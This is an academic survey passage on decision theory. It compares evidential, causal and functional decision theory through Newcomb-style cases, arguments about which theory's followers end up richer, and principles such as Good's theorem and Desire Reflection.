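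Selective CDT has trouble when the agent has small doubts, though. If Suzie is only 99% confident that P determines her choice, she isn't certain that any outcome would break the laws. Sandgren and Williamson leave open what she should do. If only certainty justifies excluding an outcome, she goes back to Bet 1.

Kment has a counterexample that doesn't depend on doubt. Yesterday someone tossed a coin with a 60% chance of tails, and Suzie has not seen the result. Bet 1 now wins $1 if P is true or the coin landed heads. Bet 2 wins $1 if P is true and the coin landed tails. Losing pays nothing. If Suzie takes Bet 1, P is false, so she has a 40% chance of winning, on heads. If she takes Bet 2, P is true, so she has a 60% chance of winning, on tails. EDT and Kment's theory both recommend Bet 2. But she could win or lose either bet without breaking any law, so selective CDT excludes no possibilities.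 Where p is the probability of P, the expected value under selective CDT is 0.6p + 0.4 for Bet 1 and 0.6p for Bet 2, so it recommends Bet 1.

Selective CDT doesn't help with the bet on the laws either. In *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* (2021), Williamson and Sandgren blame the problem on the standard account of what would have happened if the agent had chosen differently, not on CDT. Gallow proposes an account on which neither the laws nor the initial state of the universe would have been different. But in *Confession of a causal decision theorist* (2022), Elga argues that such repairs are limited, because no theory that scores actions by supposing that the agent performs them can both endorse well-supported deterministic laws and recommend two-boxing in a related version of Newcomb's problem.

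### Too many correlations and too few

Yudkowsky and Soares explain the failures of both theories by saying that EDT respects too many correlations and CDT too few. Levinstein and Soares similarly say that EDT counts spurious correlations as relevant to decisions, while CDT dismisses relevant ones as spurious. In their view, a correlation is relevant if it holds because something depends on the output of the agent's decision procedure. Death's forecast depends on that output, but whether there are termites does not. FDT therefore recommends buying the coin and climbing Olympus, but not paying the blackmailer.

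Defenders of CDT can accept this verdict on EDT, but the verdict on CDT rests on an assumption they deny. They know that the agent's choice is correlated with Death's location, but they don't think this is a reason for action, because nothing the agent does now can change where Death is going. Levinstein and Soares reply that if the agent had gone to Aleppo instead, Death would have been there too, at least on a very natural reading, but this is false on the account of counterfactuals that defenders of CDT use.

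Levinstein and Soares also admit that FDT lacks a full theory of what would be true if a decision procedure had a different output, and of when two procedures are similar enough to count as the same. Until it has one, deciding which correlations are relevant will depend partly on judgements about the cases the diagnosis is meant to explain.

Whether CDT overlooks a relevant correlation in Egan's psychopath button case depends on what psychopathy is. Soares and Levinstein assume that being a psychopath is partly a matter of how one would decide in various situations, and on that assumption they say that FDT recommends not pressing. They say that one could instead model psychopathy on the lesion in Murder Lesion, which influences people's actions but does not depend on their decision procedure. When they fill in the details of Murder Lesion, FDT recommends shooting, although they accept that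 people who shoot may do worse on average.

The diagnosis doesn't fit the bet on the laws. The agent's choice there is not evidence about whether L is true, so there is no correlation for CDT to leave out. CDT gives the wrong answer because of what it assumes would happen to the laws if the agent chose differently, and adding correlations would not correct that assumption.

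## Which theory's followers end up richer

Followers of EDT or CDT can usually reject the verdict on a case that seems to count against their theory. Average returns look like a more neutral test. Nobody disputes that one-boxers usually end up much richer than two-boxers. Lewis reports that one-boxers taunted two-boxers by asking why they weren't rich if they were so smart, and philosophers still call the argument from average returns "Why ain'cha rich?"

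### The argument

Ahmed and Price (2011), in *Arntzenius on "Why ain'cha rich?"*, defend a version with four steps:

1. One-boxing has a higher average return than two-boxing.
2. Everyone can see that it does.
3. So one-boxing foreseeably does better.
4. So CDT commits its followers to an option that foreseeably does worse.

They conclude that one-boxing is rational.

The argument uses average winnings to rule out luck. In Gallow's *Riches and Rationality*, a dialogue between a one-boxer and a two-boxer, the one-boxer explains that over enough rounds a player's average winnings will almost certainly be close to the expected amount. The rounds repeat the same choice only if players don't learn from earlier ones. Wells's *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* (2019) therefore stipulates that players forget each round and always believe they are choosing only once.

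Wells points out that the argument is circular if it assumes that a rational action is one with the highest expected return, because expected return in this sense is V, the quantity that EDT tells agents to maximize. He thinks the argument works better as an inference to the best explanation. One-boxers are richer than two-boxers, and the proposed explanation is that one-boxers choose rationally and two-boxers don't. Defenders of CDT then need another explanation for the difference.

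### The reply about opportunities

Their usual explanation is that one-boxers had better opportunities. Imagine 1,000 people of each kind facing a predictor who is right 99% of the time:

| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxers | 990 people get $1,000,000 | 10 people get $0 | $990,000 |
| Two-boxers | 10 people get $1,001,000 | 990 people get $1,000 | $11,000 |

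Two-boxers do better than one-boxers whose boxes have the same contents. One-boxers have the higher average only because far more of them found a full box. Lewis says that two-boxers never had a choice about whether to have a million, since for most of them there was no million to take. He quotes Gibbard and Harper's moral that a good enough predictor can reward irrationality richly if she chooses to. Lewis prefers the term "pre-reward" to "reward", because the choice does not cause the reward.

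Lewis hoped that both sides could accept this moral, whichever theory of rationality is true. He then found that a follower of EDT can consistently reject it. Suppose the predictor announces that she will put a million in the opaque box only for people she expects to make the choice EDT counts as irrational. If that choice is one-boxing, a one-boxer can expect a million and a two-boxer can't, so EDT recommends one-boxing after all. If it is two-boxing, EDT recommends two-boxing for the same reason. If EDT were indifferent, nobody would get a million, and two-boxing would be better by $1,000. All three cases are contradictory, so the predictor can't carry out her policy.

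Followers of EDT therefore never have to say, as followers of CDT do in every ordinary Newcomb problem, that they knowingly made the rational choice while the predictor reserved the million for the irrational one. Lewis's result explains why he called the debate a standoff, but it concerns only problems in which the predictor rewards one particular choice, so it leaves open whether EDT's followers could end up poorer in some other way.

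### Bluecomb

Wells supports the reply about opportunities with a case called Bluecomb. The boxes are the same as in Newcomb's problem, but a reliable observer fills the opaque box if she judges that the agent has blue eyes. Every month, a blue-eyed agent takes one box and a green-eyed agent takes both. The blue-eyed agent usually gets $1,000,000 and the green-eyed agent $1,000.

The blue-eyed agent is richer but chooses badly, leaving $1,000 behind every month. If most one-boxers happened to have blue eyes, one-boxers would be richer too, but this would be no reason to one-box. Wells thinks Newcomb's problem is similar. Suppose the predictor scans people's brains for a neural property that most one-boxers have and most two-boxers lack. One-boxers are then richer because they tend to have this property, and the predictor gives $1 million to people who have it.

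Bluecomb and Newcomb's problem differ in what the agent knows. People know the colour of their own eyes, so in Bluecomb taking one box is no evidence of a full box, and EDT recommends taking both. Wells accepts this, and attributes the bad advice to an imaginary "insane theory". In Newcomb's problem, the agent doesn't know whether they have the neural property, and their choice is strong evidence about it. A defender of EDT can therefore accept Wells's verdict on Bluecomb by comparing only people with the same evidence. Two-boxers earn more among people who know they have blue eyes, while one-boxers earn more among people who know only what the agent in Newcomb's problem knows.

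Defenders of FDT can distinguish the predictor from the observer in Bluecomb in the same way they distinguish the predictor from the smoking lesion, since eye colour does not depend on the agent's decision procedure. So although Bluecomb shows that a group can be richer without choosing better, it persuades people to two-box only if they already think the neural property is like eye colour.

### Did the two-boxer have an opportunity?

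Ahmed (2019), in *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*, challenges the claim that two-boxers had no opportunity to make the million. He starts from a kind of example that Harry Frankfurt introduced in 1969 to show that people can be responsible for actions they could not have avoided. In one such example, a surgeon called Black has put a chip in Jones's brain. A certain brain pattern always occurs shortly before Jones chooses to vote for McCain, though it can also occur without that choice following. If the chip detects the pattern, Black will make Jones vote for Obama. The pattern never occurs, and Jones votes for Obama without interference. Frankfurt's supporters say that Jones had no opportunity to vote for McCain.

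Ahmed then moves Black's control from Jones's brain to the voting machine. If the chip detects the pattern, Black reprograms the machine so that both buttons record a vote for Obama. Jones can still press the McCain button, but he has no opportunity to record a vote for McCain.

Finally, Ahmed replaces the votes with money. Pressing button O pays $1,000 and pressing button M pays nothing. If the chip detects the pattern that always precedes a choice of M, Black adds $1,000,000 whichever button Jones presses. Jones knows all this. This is a Newcomb problem in which pressing M corresponds to one-boxing and pressing O to two-boxing. Suppose the pattern never occurs and Jones presses O, getting $1,000. If the earlier verdicts are right, Jones had an opportunity to press M, but no opportunity to press M without getting a million. Ahmed concludes that Jones had an opportunity to get a million,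 so he can't blame his poverty on a lack of opportunity.

Ahmed's conclusion applies only to people who agree that Black removes Jones's opportunities in the original case. One could also object that Jones had no opportunity to press M, because the pattern that always precedes doing so was absent. Or a two-boxer could set opportunities aside and argue that, because the pattern was absent, Jones would have got nothing if he had pressed M. This would be enough for a follower of CDT, though a one-boxer will deny that this is what matters.

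### The baseball bets

Some critics of EDT have tried to turn the argument from returns against it. Arntzenius gave the best-known example in 2008. The Yankees and the Red Sox play a long series of games, and the Yankees win 90% of them. Before each game, the agent must bet on one of the teams. A perfect predictor first tells the agent whether their bet will win, but not which team will win. The payoffs are:

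| | The bet wins | The bet loses |
|---|---|---|
| On the Yankees | +$1 | −$2 |
| On the Red Sox | +$2 | −$1 |

If the predictor says that the bet will win, EDT values a bet on the Red Sox at $2 and a bet on the Yankees at $1. If she says that it will lose, the values are −$1 and −$2. EDT therefore recommends the Red Sox whatever she says. But the Red Sox win only 10% of the games, so the average result is:

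0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × (−1) = −$0.70

Under CDT, the agent cannot affect who wins, and the predictor's announcement on its own is no evidence about it. The agent therefore uses the 90% figure for both bets:

U(Yankees) = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−2) = 0.70

U(Red Sox) = 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 2 = −0.70

CDT recommends the Yankees, so its followers gain an average of $0.70 a game while EDT's followers lose $0.70.

In one of their two objections, Ahmed and Price argue that the example is subtly incoherent, drawing on Michael Dummett's work on when someone can coherently believe that present actions affect the past. The agent's position is certainly strange, because once they know that their bet will win, they seem able to decide which team wins by choosing which one to back.

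They also object that Arntzenius averages over the wrong set of bets. Wells, who agrees that the example fails, explains that it mixes two points of view. Before hearing the predictor, the agent expects to do worse by backing the Red Sox, but EDT does not yet recommend backing them. After hearing her, the agent expects to do better by backing the Red Sox, because their backers gain $2 rather than $1 among people told they will win, and lose less than Yankees backers among people told they will lose.

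This objection resembles the two-boxers' reply. Two-boxers compare people whose opaque boxes have the same contents, and Ahmed and Price compare people who have heard the same announcement. In both cases, the group that does better within each comparison has the lower overall average. In a blog post on Ahmed's book, Schwarz asks why the agent's information at the moment of choice should decide which comparison matters. He argues that assuming it does amounts to assuming EDT. Evidentialists answer that agents can use only what they know, which includes the predictor's announcement but not the contents of the opaque box.

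CDT's gain of $0.70 also depends on the assumption that the agent has no opinion about which bet they will make. Suppose instead that they expect to follow CDT and bet on the Yankees, and then hear that their bet will lose. They should now expect the Red Sox to win, which makes the Red Sox the better bet under CDT. But if they then expect to bet on the Red Sox, the Yankees become the better bet. Wells compares this to Death in Damascus and concludes that a self-aware follower of CDT would pay a small fee to silence the predictor, as a follower of EDT would.

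### Newcomb Coin Toss

Wells wanted a case that avoids these problems and gives everyone an equal opportunity. He starts with a box that contains either a check for $6,000 or an invoice for $4,000, depending on the toss of a fair coin. The agent can take the box for free or buy it for $3,000. People who take it for free gain an average of $1,000, and people who buy it lose an average of $2,000. Both groups get the check half the time, so the difference in returns here does reflect the quality of the choices.

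Newcomb Coin Toss adds a predictor and a light. After the coin toss has settled what is in the box, the predictor forecasts whether the agent will buy it. She then sets the light as follows:

| | Forecasts buying | Forecasts taking it for free |
|---|---|---|
| Check in the box | Tosses a coin: on or off | On |
| Invoice in the box | Off | Tosses a coin: on or off |

At stage one, the agent can look at the light for free or pay $2,000 to avoid seeing it. At stage two, they either buy the box or take it for free.

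Suppose that the predictor is never wrong and the light is on at stage two. If the agent buys the box, the predictor must have forecast buying, and the light can then be on only if the box contains the check. Buying is therefore worth a certain $3,000. Taking the box for free gives a two-thirds chance of the check and a one-third chance of the invoice, for an expected value of about $2,667, so EDT recommends buying.

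If the light is off, taking the box for free makes the invoice certain and is worth −$4,000. Buying leaves a one-third chance of the check, so it is worth about −$3,667. EDT again recommends buying.

| What the agent has seen | V(buying) | V(taking it for free) |
|---|---|---|
| Light on | $3,000 | $2,667 |
| Light off | −$3,667 | −$4,000 |
| Nothing | −$2,000 | $1,000 |

The last row is different because, for someone who hasn't seen the light, the choice gives no evidence about the coin toss. Wells also does the calculation for a predictor who is right 99% of the time, and EDT recommends the same choices.

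At stage one, a follower of EDT can foresee all this. If they look at the light, they will buy the box whatever they see and lose $2,000 on average. If they pay the fee, they will take the box for free, which on average turns the $1,000 gain into a $1,000 loss. EDT therefore recommends paying the fee.

Under CDT, buying the box is worth $3,000 less than taking it for free, whatever the agent believes about its contents. A follower of CDT expects to take it for free whether or not they see the light, so has no reason to pay the fee. They gain an average of $1,000 a round, while a follower of EDT loses an average of $1,000.

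The predictor can't favour either group by changing what is in the box, since a coin toss settles that before she arrives. Wells concludes that the best explanation of the difference is that CDT gives better advice. He also rejects the excuse that EDT's followers lose money only because they can't bind themselves, since CDT's followers can't either.

### Do Wells's agents face the same problem?

Ahmed's *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere* (2020) denies that Wells has described a decision problem in which EDT's followers do worse than CDT's despite having equal opportunities. Ahmed derives four possible problems from Wells's example and argues that EDT's followers do at least as well as CDT's in each. He adds a case of his own in which the opportunities are equal but CDT's followers end up poorer.

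Isaacs and Levinstein, who reject EDT, agree with Ahmed that the comparison is flawed. They point out that the two agents expect to do different things at stage two, so they do not face the same decision at stage one. If the agents have the same expectations, the two theories agree about stage one. Someone who expects to buy the box after seeing the light should pay the fee under either theory, because losing an average of $1,000 is better than losing $2,000. Someone who expects to take the box for free after seeing the light should keep the $2,000.

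The theories disagree at stage two, but EDT does better there if we compare people who have seen the same light. Buyers average $3,000 when the light is on and −$3,667 when it is off, and in each case people who take the box for free average $333 less. Buyers do worse overall because they see the light on only a quarter of the time, compared with three quarters for people who take the box for free. A defender of EDT can therefore say that its followers never make the choice with the lower average return among people in their position. Wells's complaint, however, is about the two stages together, over which someone who follows CDT ends up $2,000 per round better off than someone who follows EDT, although the same kind of coin toss determines what is in their boxes.

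In *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, Weatherson (2024) argues that Ahmed's complaint about expectations would also rule out the original argument for one-boxing. In Newcomb's problem, someone who expects to follow CDT thinks the opaque box is probably empty, while someone who expects to follow EDT thinks it is probably full. If agents with different expectations can't fairly be compared, one-boxers can't appeal to their greater wealth. A defender of EDT might reply that the expectations in Newcomb's problem concern the choice the agent is making, whereas those in Wells's case concern a later one, but it isn't obvious why this would make only the first comparison fair.

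### Wealth created and wealth held

Gallow looks for a connection between rationality and riches that a two-boxer could accept. The two-boxer in the dialogue first proposes that an option is irrational if, when an agent chooses it, the alternative would have earned more. This counts against one-boxing, since one-boxers would have earned another $1,000 by taking both boxes.

The proposal fails in a game with a black door and a white door. A predictor who is right 80% of the time puts $100 behind the door she expects the player not to choose. Players who choose either door average $20 and would have averaged $80 by choosing the other, so both choices are irrational under the proposal.

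The two-boxer then tries to equalize opportunities by having the agent deliberate until neither option looks better. This approach has a problem in a game with two envelopes. Envelope Y always contains $20. Envelope X contains $100 if the predictor forecast Y and nothing if she forecast X, and she is right 90% of the time. Always choosing X earns an average of $10, and always choosing Y earns $20. Deliberation ends with the agent having a seven-eighths chance of choosing X and believing there is a 20% chance that it contains the $100, so both envelopes seem to be worth $20. But that calculation leaves out the predictor's ability to foresee each pick. With that included, an agent who picks X seven-eighths of the time averages $11.25.

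Gallow's two-boxer finally gives up trying to equalize opportunities and measures how much wealth a choice creates. For a choice between two options, A and B, the wealth created by choosing A is:

Σ P(K|A) × [u(A,K) − u(B,K)]

This takes the background states that the agent can expect if they choose A, as EDT does, but counts only how much better A is than B in each of them. An option is irrational if it creates less wealth than the alternative would:

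| Game | Option | Average wealth held | Average wealth created |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | One-boxing | $990,000 | −$1,000 |
| | Two-boxing | $11,000 | $1,000 |
| Doors | Either door | $20 | −$60 |
| Envelopes | X | $10 | −$10 |
| | Y | $20 | −$70 |

On this measure, the agent should two-box and may choose either door. A two-boxer can say that one-boxers are like people who inherit a fortune and then waste part of it. The dialogue supports this with a variant where the predictor pays the million into the agent's bank account the day before the choice. Leaving the thousand behind then plainly adds nothing to the agent's fortune, and this variant seems the same as the original in every way that matters.

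The new measure's result in the envelope game is harder to accept. The agent must choose X, even though people who choose X average half as much as people who choose Y. The one-boxer in the dialogue calls this silly and repeats the original question. The two-boxer answers that people who choose Y have far more money available to them and waste more of it. The one-boxer also thinks one-boxers deserve credit for their full boxes, since one-boxing is evidence that the box is full. Gallow's proposal gives followers of CDT a consistent account of why they aren't rich, but this account is no more neutral than EDT's, because a choice gets credit only for the difference it makes.

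### A signalling game

Weatherson uses Gallow's form of CDT to construct another case in which EDT earns less. A fair coin lands, and the agent sees the result but the predictor does not. The agent then publicly chooses Up or Down, and the predictor guesses how the coin landed. Before the game, she reliably forecasts the agent's whole strategy, meaning what they would choose after heads and what they would choose after tails. The agent's payoffs are:

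| | She guesses heads | She guesses tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, Up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, Down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, Up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, Down | 0 | 44 |

After heads, everyone should choose Up, and the predictor knows this. If she forecasts that the agent will also choose Up after tails, seeing Up tells her nothing, so she guesses at random. She also guesses at random if the agent surprises her by choosing Down. But if she forecasts Down after tails, she will take Up to mean heads and Down to mean tails. After tails, the agent therefore faces these average payoffs:

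| | She forecast Up after tails | She forecast Down after tails |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 34 | 40 |
| Down | 22 | 44 |

Since the forecast is reliable, EDT compares 34 for Up with 44 for Down and recommends Down. Gallow's theory recommends Up because it compares the wealth each choice creates, which is 34 − 22 = 12 for Up and 44 − 40 = 4 for Down.

A follower of EDT then gets 40 after heads and 44 after tails, an average of 42. A follower of Gallow's theory chooses Up in both cases, so the predictor always guesses at random, and the four possible payoffs of 40, 400, 40 and 28 average 127. The two agents have the same expectations about a later choice. After tails, they have the same evidence, and both believe they would have chosen Up after heads.

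Different versions of CDT disagree about cases like this, where neither Up nor Down is better in both columns, so the result doesn't favor CDT in general. Weatherson notes that Arntzenius and Johan Gustafsson would follow EDT here, while Jack Spencer and Melissa Fusco would permit either choice. A defender of EDT can also point out that after tails, EDT's followers get 44 and Gallow's get only 34. EDT's followers do worse after heads, when both agents choose Up but the predictor can tell what a follower of EDT has seen.

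Weatherson argues against comparisons of returns, not against EDT. He replaces the payoff of 400 with an unknown amount x. Always choosing Up then averages (108 + x)/4, which exceeds EDT's 42 only if x exceeds 60. But x is a payoff after heads, and the theories disagree only about what to do after tails. As long as x is positive, it doesn't affect what either theory recommends. Weatherson concludes that defenders of EDT can't consistently appeal to returns, because the richer group may owe its success to something that neither group has reason to consider when choosing. He leaves open whether people who judge actions by what it would have been best to plan at the start can use such arguments.

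### What a fair comparison would need

One response is to compare returns across many kinds of problem. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, argues that EDT is not vindicated just because its followers end up richer in Newcomb problems, since this success does not generalize. The Torture problem is one exception, because the people who pay only end up poorer. But the result of any wider comparison depends on which problems it includes and how often each occurs.

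A comparison must also say when two people face the same choice. Schwarz imagines a dinner at which the host offers excellent food to people who have endorsed CDT and rotten meat or stale bread to people who have endorsed EDT. The first group eats better, but this is no evidence for CDT, because the groups chose from different menus. Defenders of different theories disagree about when this has happened in Newcomb's problem. Ahmed counts choices as the same if the agents have the same information, while Schwarz also requires the relevant facts outside their control to be the same. Defenders of FDT may count everyone who enters the same general set-up, whatever they then see. Each way of counting gives a different pattern of winners:

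| What must be the same | Who earns more with an opaque box | Who earns more if both boxes are transparent |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's information | One-boxers | Two-boxers |
| The contents of the boxes | Two-boxers | Two-boxers |
| Only the general set-up | One-boxers | One-boxers |

Ahmed complains that two-boxers have no neutral reason for holding the contents of the box fixed. Schwarz accepts this, but says Ahmed has no neutral reason for holding only the agent's information fixed.

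Ideally, a fair comparison would give agents the same evidence and equally good opportunities. Such a comparison can't separate EDT from CDT in a single choice, because they disagree only when the action is evidence about the background state. In those cases, people with the same evidence who choose differently will face different background states at different rates, as one-boxers face a full box more often than two-boxers do. If both groups found a full box half the time, the predictor would be right about each group only half the time. One-boxing would then no longer be evidence that the box is full, and EDT would also recommend two-boxing.

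## Paying not to know, and plans that are not kept

Comparing the returns of each theory's followers doesn't settle the dispute, because the two sides disagree about which people face the same problem. Critics can avoid this disagreement by comparing one agent's judgements at two times. Suppose an agent keeps the same theory and values and changes only by learning. If they would pay now to stop themselves acting on what they learn, either their present judgement or their later one seems to be wrong, yet the theory recommends both. Newcomb Coin Toss creates this conflict for EDT, whose followers pay $2,000 to avoid seeing a light.

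### Good's theorem

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that making a free observation before choosing never lowers an agent's expected utility, and raises it if the observation might change their choice. Skyrms reports in *The Value of Knowledge* that Frank Ramsey had sketched a version of the theorem in two unpublished pages in the 1920s.

Suppose a ticket costs $6 and pays $10 if a fair coin has landed heads. Buying it loses $1 on average, so an agent who has to choose without seeing the coin declines and gets nothing. An agent who can look at the coin first will buy after heads, gaining $4, and decline after tails. Looking is therefore worth $2 on average.

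The general proof compares two sums. Let E stand for a possible observation, and let U(A|E) be the expected utility of action A after observing E:

Choosing now: the highest value, over all actions A, of Σ P(E) × U(A|E)

Observing first: Σ P(E) × (the highest value of U(A|E) over all actions A)

Someone who chooses now has to pick a single action for every observation they might have made. Someone who observes first can pick the best action for each observation, so their total can't be lower. The proof makes four assumptions:

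- The observation is free. It costs nothing and does not change how good any outcome is. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, gives the example of a plot summary that spoils a crime novel, which a reader can sensibly refuse.
- Making the observation does not affect the facts that matter. Skyrms's example of a violation comes from a film in which Costello makes sure that a match is dry by lighting it.
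- The agent is certain to respond rationally, by conditionalizing (replacing P(K) with P(K|E) for each background state K) and then choosing the best action.
- An action's expected utility depends on the unconditional probabilities of the states, as it does in Savage's theory and in CDT.

EDT doesn't meet the last condition, and Skyrms used a variation on Newcomb's problem to show that the theorem fails for it.

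### Paying not to look in the box

In a version that Wells calls Viewcomb, the agent can either look inside the opaque box for free before choosing or pay a fee to choose without looking. The predictor has forecast only whether the agent will one-box or two-box, and she is right 90% of the time.

After looking, a follower of EDT will two-box whatever they see, since $1,001,000 is better than $1,000,000 and $1,000 is better than nothing. An agent who foresees this will calculate:

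V(looking) = 0.1 × 1,001,000 + 0.9 × 1,000 = 101,000

V(not looking) = 0.9 × 1,000,000 + 0.1 × 0 − fee = 900,000 − fee

EDT therefore recommends paying any fee up to $799,000 to avoid looking. Good's proof fails here because it assumes each observation has the same probability whether or not the agent looks. Under EDT, the box has a 90% chance of being full if the agent one-boxes without looking, and a 10% chance if they look.

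A defender of EDT can say that seeing the money does no harm in itself. Looking is bad news because people who look go on to two-box, and the predictor has usually foreseen this. If the fee is $100,000, people who pay it average $800,000, while followers of CDT average $101,000. Wells accepts that Viewcomb provides no argument against EDT based on returns.

But this reply doesn't remove the conflict. Before the agent looks, the plan of looking and then one-boxing has an expected value of $900,000 under EDT, which is higher than that of paying any fee to avoid looking. The agent pays only because they know that EDT will recommend two-boxing once they have looked.

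Someone who should study for tomorrow's test but doesn't want to might try to rationalize not studying by doing something that would make it false that they should. In *Evidence and Rationalization*, Wells suggests that this kind of rationalization is impossible, but argues that if EDT is true, it is possible and sometimes advisable.

An agent's plans can also be good news. In *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018) imagine a parasite that has unpleasant effects and also attracts people to cats. The agent may later meet a kitten, but can first pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it. EDT recommends against petting the kitten, just as it recommends against smoking in the smoking lesion problem.

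Whether EDT recommends seeing the doctor depends on what the agent counts as evidence. If they count only their next action, they see the doctor. If they count their whole plan, the intention to leave the kitten alone is already evidence against having the parasite, so they skip the doctor. CDT recommends seeing the doctor and petting the kitten either way, because it doesn't treat the agent's own actions as evidence about the parasite.

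### When CDT recommends ignorance

In Viewcomb, a CDT agent has no reason to pay, because they will two-box whether or not they look. Skyrms argued that Good's theorem holds for CDT in general, as long as the information is free and is only about the background state. Schwarz doubts the argument and describes two cases in which CDT recommends refusing free information.

In one of them, an agent chooses between a black box and a white box, and can first look out of the window to check for rain. A reliable predictor has forecast whether they will look. She put $1 in the black box if she forecast that they would, or $2 in the white box if she forecast that they wouldn't. The other box is empty, and the agent thinks the two forecasts are equally likely.

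If the agent checks, they will become confident that the predictor foresaw it, and will take the black box. If they don't check, they will take the white box. When deciding whether to check, though, a follower of CDT gives each forecast a probability of one half:

U(checking) = 0.5 × 1 = 0.50

U(not checking) = 0.5 × 2 = 1.00

CDT would therefore recommend paying up to 50 cents to avoid checking. The weather itself is irrelevant, but checking is evidence about the forecast. The agent ignores this evidence when deciding whether to check but uses it when choosing a box.

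In Schwarz's other case, a psychologist has worked out which of two boxes the agent would take if they had no reason to prefer either, and has put $1 in that box. Someone who saw her do this offers the agent a note that names the box and has a 90% chance of being right. Without the note, the agent can expect to pick the box with the money and get $1, but if they read the note, they will follow it and get 90 cents on average.

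Refusing the note is sensible, and EDT recommends refusing it too. So whether an agent's refusal of free information discredits the theory they follow depends on why they refuse.

### Desire Reflection

Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, proposes a more direct test of whether an agent's judgements are consistent. Under his principle, Desire Reflection, an agent should find something exactly as desirable now as they expect to find it later. Tastes can still change, so someone can prefer bananas today and know that they will prefer oranges tomorrow. But they shouldn't want a banana for tomorrow's lunch if they know that tomorrow morning they will want an orange for it.

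Arntzenius needs only a weaker principle, which forbids a mismatch that arises merely from conditionalizing on new evidence. To support it, he imagines a friend who starts with the same beliefs and values as the agent and then learns more. The friend can't pass on the information but can give advice, and surely the agent should follow the advice. The agent's better-informed future self is like this friend.

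In his case against EDT, Mary faces Newcomb's problem with a predictor who is right 90% of the time. The opaque box contains $10 or nothing, and the other box contains $1. Mary types her choice into a computer. She sees what is in the boxes before anyone reads her choice, by which time she is no longer quite sure what she typed.

Under EDT, before Mary sees what is in the opaque box, one-boxing is worth $9 and two-boxing is worth $2. After she sees, one-boxing will be worth $10 and two-boxing $11 if the box is full, or $0 and $1 respectively if it is empty. So Mary now prefers one-boxing by $7, but she is certain that she will soon wish she had two-boxed, because two-boxing will then be worth $1 more.

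This happens because EDT uses probabilities conditional on actions. If an agent expects to respond to evidence rationally, the average of their possible later probabilities for a full box must equal their present probability. But the average of their later probabilities for a full box given one-boxing need not equal the present one. CDT uses only the unconditional probabilities of background states, so an agent who follows it expects the value they later assign to each action to equal, on average, the value they assign now. This holds only if the background states are detailed enough that each state and action together settle the outcome, or at least its chances.

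A 2008 blog post, *Desire Reflection*, replies that a conditional form of the principle follows from the corresponding principle about belief. In this form, if an agent assumes that they will later value an action at some amount, they should value it at that amount now. Mary satisfies this form because if she assumes that she will later value one-boxing at $10, she is assuming that the box is full, which makes one-boxing worth $10 to her now.

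Mary therefore agrees with her later self about what each action is worth if the box is full and if it is empty. They disagree only because EDT assigns a different probability to the box being full for each action. A defender of EDT accepts such differences when rejecting the dominance argument for two-boxing, and can accept them here too. But the defender must still explain why an agent shouldn't defer to a better-informed self who uses the same theory. Another post, *Preference Reflection (EDC, ch.7, part 2)*, discusses a similar principle about preferences and says that defenders of EDT need to explain what is wrong with it.

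Followers of CDT can also foresee regret. Arntzenius illustrates this with Egan's psychopath button. On the earlier figures, pressing is worth 8.1 to Paul while he thinks there is a 1% chance he will press. It would be worth −81 if he became sure he would press, and 9 if he became sure he wouldn't. Weighted by his current probabilities, these values average 8.1, so Paul satisfies Desire Reflection, yet he would regret either decision as soon as he made it. Arntzenius regards this as a real problem for CDT and developed his account of deliberation to solve it.

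### Conflicts that both theories share

Some changes of mind affect followers of both theories. In the philosopher Derek Parfit's hitchhiker case, an agent is dying in the desert. Death would be as bad for them as losing $1,000,000. A driver offers to take them to the city if they agree to withdraw $1,000 there and give it to her. She can't enforce the agreement, but Yudkowsky and Soares suppose that she can detect lies with 99% accuracy.

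Once the agent is in the city, paying costs $1,000 and achieves nothing, so CDT recommends refusing. EDT also recommends refusing, because the agent already knows they are safe and paying would give them no further evidence of their survival. An agent who foresees this can't honestly say they will pay, and the driver usually leaves them to die. Before the driver decides, both theories would recommend that the agent bind themselves to pay.

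The transparent Newcomb problem has the same structure. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in the main box only if she predicts that the agent, on seeing both boxes full, would leave the $1,000 behind. An agent who sees both full gets $1,000 more by two-boxing, so EDT and CDT both recommend it. Agents who follow either theory therefore usually find the main box empty and leave with $1,000.

Yudkowsky and Soares credit this version to Gary Drescher, but Gibbard and Harper had already described transparent boxes in 1978. Meacham's *Binding and Its Consequences* (2010) discusses a form of their case in which the predictor forecasts either one-boxing or two-boxing. Meacham has to exclude agents who would one-box on seeing an empty box and two-box on seeing a full one, because any forecast about them would lead them to do the opposite. Drescher's rule avoids this problem because it depends only on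 what the agent would do on seeing both boxes full.

Yudkowsky and Soares ask why some philosophers would pay the driver but take both transparent boxes. Perhaps death in the desert stands out in the first story and the extra $1,000 in the second. The hitchhiker also owes the driver their life, which gives the story moral overtones. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that intuitions this sensitive to framing deserve little trust.

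The moral difference between the two cases may matter more than this suggests. If the agent cares about keeping their word, paying has a value that the figures leave out, and either theory could recommend it. The hitchhiker case tests the theories only if the agent cares only about money and survival. The transparent-box case doesn't involve gratitude, and the common view is that the agent should two-box. Arntzenius calls people who one-box after seeing the contents "insane", and denies that their wealth shows they are rational.

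### CDT before and after the forecast

With the usual opaque box, a follower of EDT plans to one-box and does so. Before the forecast, a follower of CDT would bind themselves to one-boxing, but after it, if not bound, they two-box.

Everitt and colleagues describe a contract that a follower of CDT would pay $300,000 to sign before the prediction is made. It makes the agent pay a further $2,000 if they two-box. Two-boxing is then worth $1,000 less than one-boxing, whatever the opaque box contains, so CDT recommends one-boxing to anyone who has signed. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, signing before the prediction raises the agent's expected winnings from $11,000 to $690,000. After the prediction, signing only loses money, so the agent refuses. A follower of EDT never needs the contract because they one-box without it.

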